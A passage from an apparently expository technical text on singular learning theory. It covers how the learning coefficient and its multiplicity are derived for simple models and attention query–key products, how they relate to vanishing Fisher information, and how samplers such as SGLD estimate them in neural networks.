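For the a·w model with true slope s, K = ½(aw − s)². If s is not zero, the region K < ε near an optimum is a strip along the hyperbola aw = s. The strip's width, and therefore its area, is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and m = 1.

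If the true slope is zero, the region is |aw| < δ, where δ = √(2ε). Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

4δ(1 + log 1/δ).

The area is of order √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2 at the origin. The logarithm comes from the arms of the region, which run along both axes. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 from its value at δ = 0.01 divides the area by 7.1, compared with 10 for a strip and 100 for a disc. Elsewhere on the axes only one weight is zero, so m = 1.

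For more complicated models, Watanabe uses a theorem of Hironaka to find coordinates gᵢ in which K is a product of powers gᵢ^(2kᵢ), times a factor that is never zero. Changing to these coordinates multiplies the volume element by powers |gᵢ|^(hᵢ). The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together. The function ½a²w² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so again λ = ½ and m = 2.

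### What λ replaces

The Bayesian free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For n examples it is approximately

nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where Lₙ is the average loss on the data. In a regular model the second term is the familiar (D/2) log n. With 10,000 examples, the last two terms come to 9.2 for two independent parameters, 4.6 for a·w with a nonzero true slope and 2.4 for a·w with a true slope of zero. These figures leave out terms that stay bounded as n grows.

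The coefficient also determines how well Bayesian learning generalises. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected error on new data as λ/n, and notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent.

Amari and colleagues' results for a higher-dimensional cone fit this formula. Suppose the cone has d angular parameters and the true distribution is at its tip. The expected error is then 1/(2n) under a uniform prior on ξ, whatever d is, and (d + 1)/(2n) under the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to |ξ|ᵈ. Both errors follow from the volume of the region K < ε. Since K is proportional to ξ², this region is an interval of ξ with length proportional to √ε. Its prior probability is proportional to ε^(1/2) under the uniform prior and to ε^((d+1)/2) under the Jeffreys prior. For maximum likelihood on the cone (ξ, ξcos θ, ξsin θ) and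 its higher-dimensional versions, the error is about d/(4n) when d is large.

Infinitely many weight settings compute the function at the tip, so a smooth, positive prior on the weights has infinite density there in the space of functions. The prior therefore favours smaller networks, and Amari and colleagues credit this effect with protecting Bayesian methods from overfitting. Criteria such as AIC and BIC, which penalise the number of parameters, are derived by assuming that estimates have a Gaussian distribution, which is false when the true function is at a singular point.

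Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under smooth, invertible changes of variables. A symmetry is such a change, and it leaves K the same, so all settings on an orbit have the same λ. For example, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the trace of the Hessian differs between them.

### The attention product

Varadarajan and colleagues calculate λ for an attention head's query–key product C = ABᵀ, where A and B are d×k matrices and k is at most d. If C has rank k, K is quadratic in the 2dk − k² dimensions of the quotient. So

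λ = (2dk − k²)/2, m = 1,

which is 4 for d = 3 and k = 2. Now suppose the true C has a lower rank r and the unused columns of A and B are zero. Then

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 otherwise.

For d = 3, k = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives λ = 5/2 + 1 = 7/2, with m = 2. We can check this by counting directions in the 12-dimensional parameter space. Five directions change C to first order and contribute 5/2, and the 3 orbit directions contribute nothing. The other 4 form two vectors V and S with two entries each, which affect C only through their product. The region |V||S| < δ has volume of order δ² log(1/δ), and δ is proportional to √ε, so this part contributes 1 to λ, and the logarithm makes m equal to 2.

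| Rank of C | Half the rank of F | λ | m | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 6 |

Subtracting k² from the parameter count and halving the result gives 4 in every row. At lower ranks, this is too high because the null directions outside the orbit contribute less to λ than ordinary directions do, while half the rank of F is too low because it leaves out directions that affect C only at second order. With d = k = 1 and r = 0, the formula gives ½ and 2, the same values as for a·w at the origin.

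The lower-rank formula does not cover settings where one factor keeps full rank. For example, C can have rank 1 while A has rank 2 and B has rank 1. F then has 5 null directions, as we saw. The fibre also has dimension 5, because the plane spanned by A's columns must contain one fixed line, and A then determines B. All 5 null directions are therefore flat, K is quadratic in the other 7, and λ = 7/2 with m = 1. As in the a·w model, the exponent λ is the same as at the more degenerate setting, and only the multiplicity m differs.

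These values also depend on the assumption that every change in C affects the attention probabilities on the data.

### How fast the Fisher metric vanishes

Shirodkar looks for the same information in F. Suppose we leave an optimum in a direction u and the KL divergence grows as c·t²ᵏ with distance t. (Here k is the order of growth, not the width of an attention head.) For k of at least 2, and under some regularity conditions,

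uᵀFu ≈ 2k²c · t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

The exponent and the constant both follow from the first nonzero change in log p. If this change is b·tᵏ, where b depends on the data, the KL divergence is ½E[b²]t²ᵏ. The derivative of log p along the path is kb·tᵏ⁻¹, and the average of its square is k²E[b²]t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

Along the path a = w = t, with a true slope of zero, K = ½t⁴, so k = 2 and the formula gives a squared length of 4t². All four entries of F equal t² on this path and the velocity is (1, 1), so computing the squared length directly also gives 4t². For the model w³x, K = ½w⁶, so k = 3 and the formula gives 9w⁴, which is the model's Fisher matrix.

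If all other directions stay non-degenerate, the smallest eigenvalue of F shrinks at the same rate. The a·w model does not meet this condition, because its eigenvalues on the path a = w = t are 2t² and 0.

A single direction with order k contributes 1/(2k) to λ, because K < ε restricts t to at most order ε^(1/(2k)). For w³x this gives the correct value, 1/6. Shirodkar proves the rule only where the fibre is smooth, and only for the slice of parameter space perpendicular to the fibre. At a = w = 0 the fibre is not smooth, because two axes cross there. Applying the rule to the diagonal path would give ¼, but λ is ½. The rule gives the wrong value because the diagonal leaves both axes at once, so its order is the sum of theirs. Shirodkar extends the method to crossings by finding an order for each smooth piece separately. Here each axis has order 1, so each gives the correct value of ½.

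A slice can give the wrong λ even when the fibre is smooth. Shirodkar's counterexample is a Gaussian with mean (ua, u³), for which K = ½(u²a² + u⁶) and the fibre is the line u = 0. K grows as u⁶ at a = 0, where the slice gives 1/6, but as u² at every other point of the fibre. The full volume near the origin is of order √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is ½ and m is 2. To get λ from a slice, we also need K to grow at the same order all along the fibre.

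In a controlled test on a two-layer linear network, Shirodkar moved the weights towards a singular point by hand. The measured exponent was 1.96 (predicted 2), and the estimated contribution to λ was 0.253 (predicted 0.25). Along ordinary training paths, the exponents did not match the predicted integers, so they could not be used to infer the order of each direction. The number of shrinking directions still tracked the true matrix's rank deficiency.

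### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for functions of two variables. Exact formulas also exist for some families, including deep linear networks. For other networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near θ* with probability proportional to

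exp( −nβLₙ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² ), where β = 1/log n.

The second term keeps the samples close to θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ( average of Lₙ(θ) over the samples − Lₙ(θ*) ).

Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the density of settings with excess loss e is proportional to e^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−nβe) gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ).

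The estimate converges slowly when m is above 1. For a·w with a true slope of zero, the estimate is 0.42 rather than 0.5 at a million examples, if Lₙ is replaced with its expected value and the second term with a flat prior on the square.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps computed on small batches. They applied the method to image models, transformers and deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate of λ and raised test accuracy. The training settings may have affected both, so this does not show that a lower λ caused the higher accuracy.

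The formula assumes that θ* is a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the estimate can be negative if training stopped before reaching one, because the samples may then have a lower loss than θ*.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks, where they could calculate the true λ. They tested arbitrary optima in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, and the most degenerate optima in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million. Plain SGLD was accurate at the arbitrary optima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. Two samplers based on RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step size of each weight, overestimated λ at the arbitrary optima but with less variance than SGLD. At the most degenerate optima, they were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. SGLD's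 average error there could also be near zero, but at step sizes where many of its runs diverged.

They recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates become impossibly high or NaN. On a small language model, SGLD could instead return plausible but wrong values, which are hard to catch because most networks have no known λ to compare with.

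None of these samplers has a convergence guarantee that covers the tests. The usual proofs assume a bound on how fast the gradient grows far from the optimum, typically a linear one. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why local sampling works as well as it does.

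### How symmetries affect the sampler

Hitchcock and Hoogland used symmetries to build their tests. Changing the basis between layers moves the weights along an orbit without changing λ, so they could apply random changes of basis to a simple optimum and still know λ at the resulting point. They had to choose these changes carefully to keep the weights numerically well behaved.

The estimate itself can differ between equivalent weights, because the term that keeps samples near θ* uses Euclidean distance. In the a·w model with a nonzero true slope, let μ = a² + w² be the nonzero eigenvalue of F. To second order, the estimate is

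½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

With 1,000 examples and γ = 100, this is 0.37 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). A smaller γ reduces the difference, but it also lets the samples move further along the orbit, where the second-order approximation fails and the gradient can become large. The largest stable step size for SGLD also depends on the weights. In the same example, it is about 0.010 at (1, 1) but only 0.00027 at (10, 0.1).

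We could reduce both problems by moving to balanced weights before sampling, or by measuring distance with a metric that the symmetries preserve. Varadarajan and colleagues propose accounting for the query–key symmetry before estimating λ, but leave testing samplers against their exact values to future work.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) separates out the part of the estimate that comes from F. It samples from two distributions with the same prior, one based on the actual KL divergence and the other on its second-order approximation, ½δᵀFδ for a change δ in the weights. The relative difference between the resulting estimates measures the effect of higher-order terms. The study used 1,260 such distributions with four chains each, across six training checkpoints. Reweighting samples from the prior takes less compute,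 but this method passed its own checks only where the posterior stayed close to the prior. At the origin of the a·w model, F is zero, so the second-order estimate would be 0 and the entire coefficient of ½ would come from higher-order terms.
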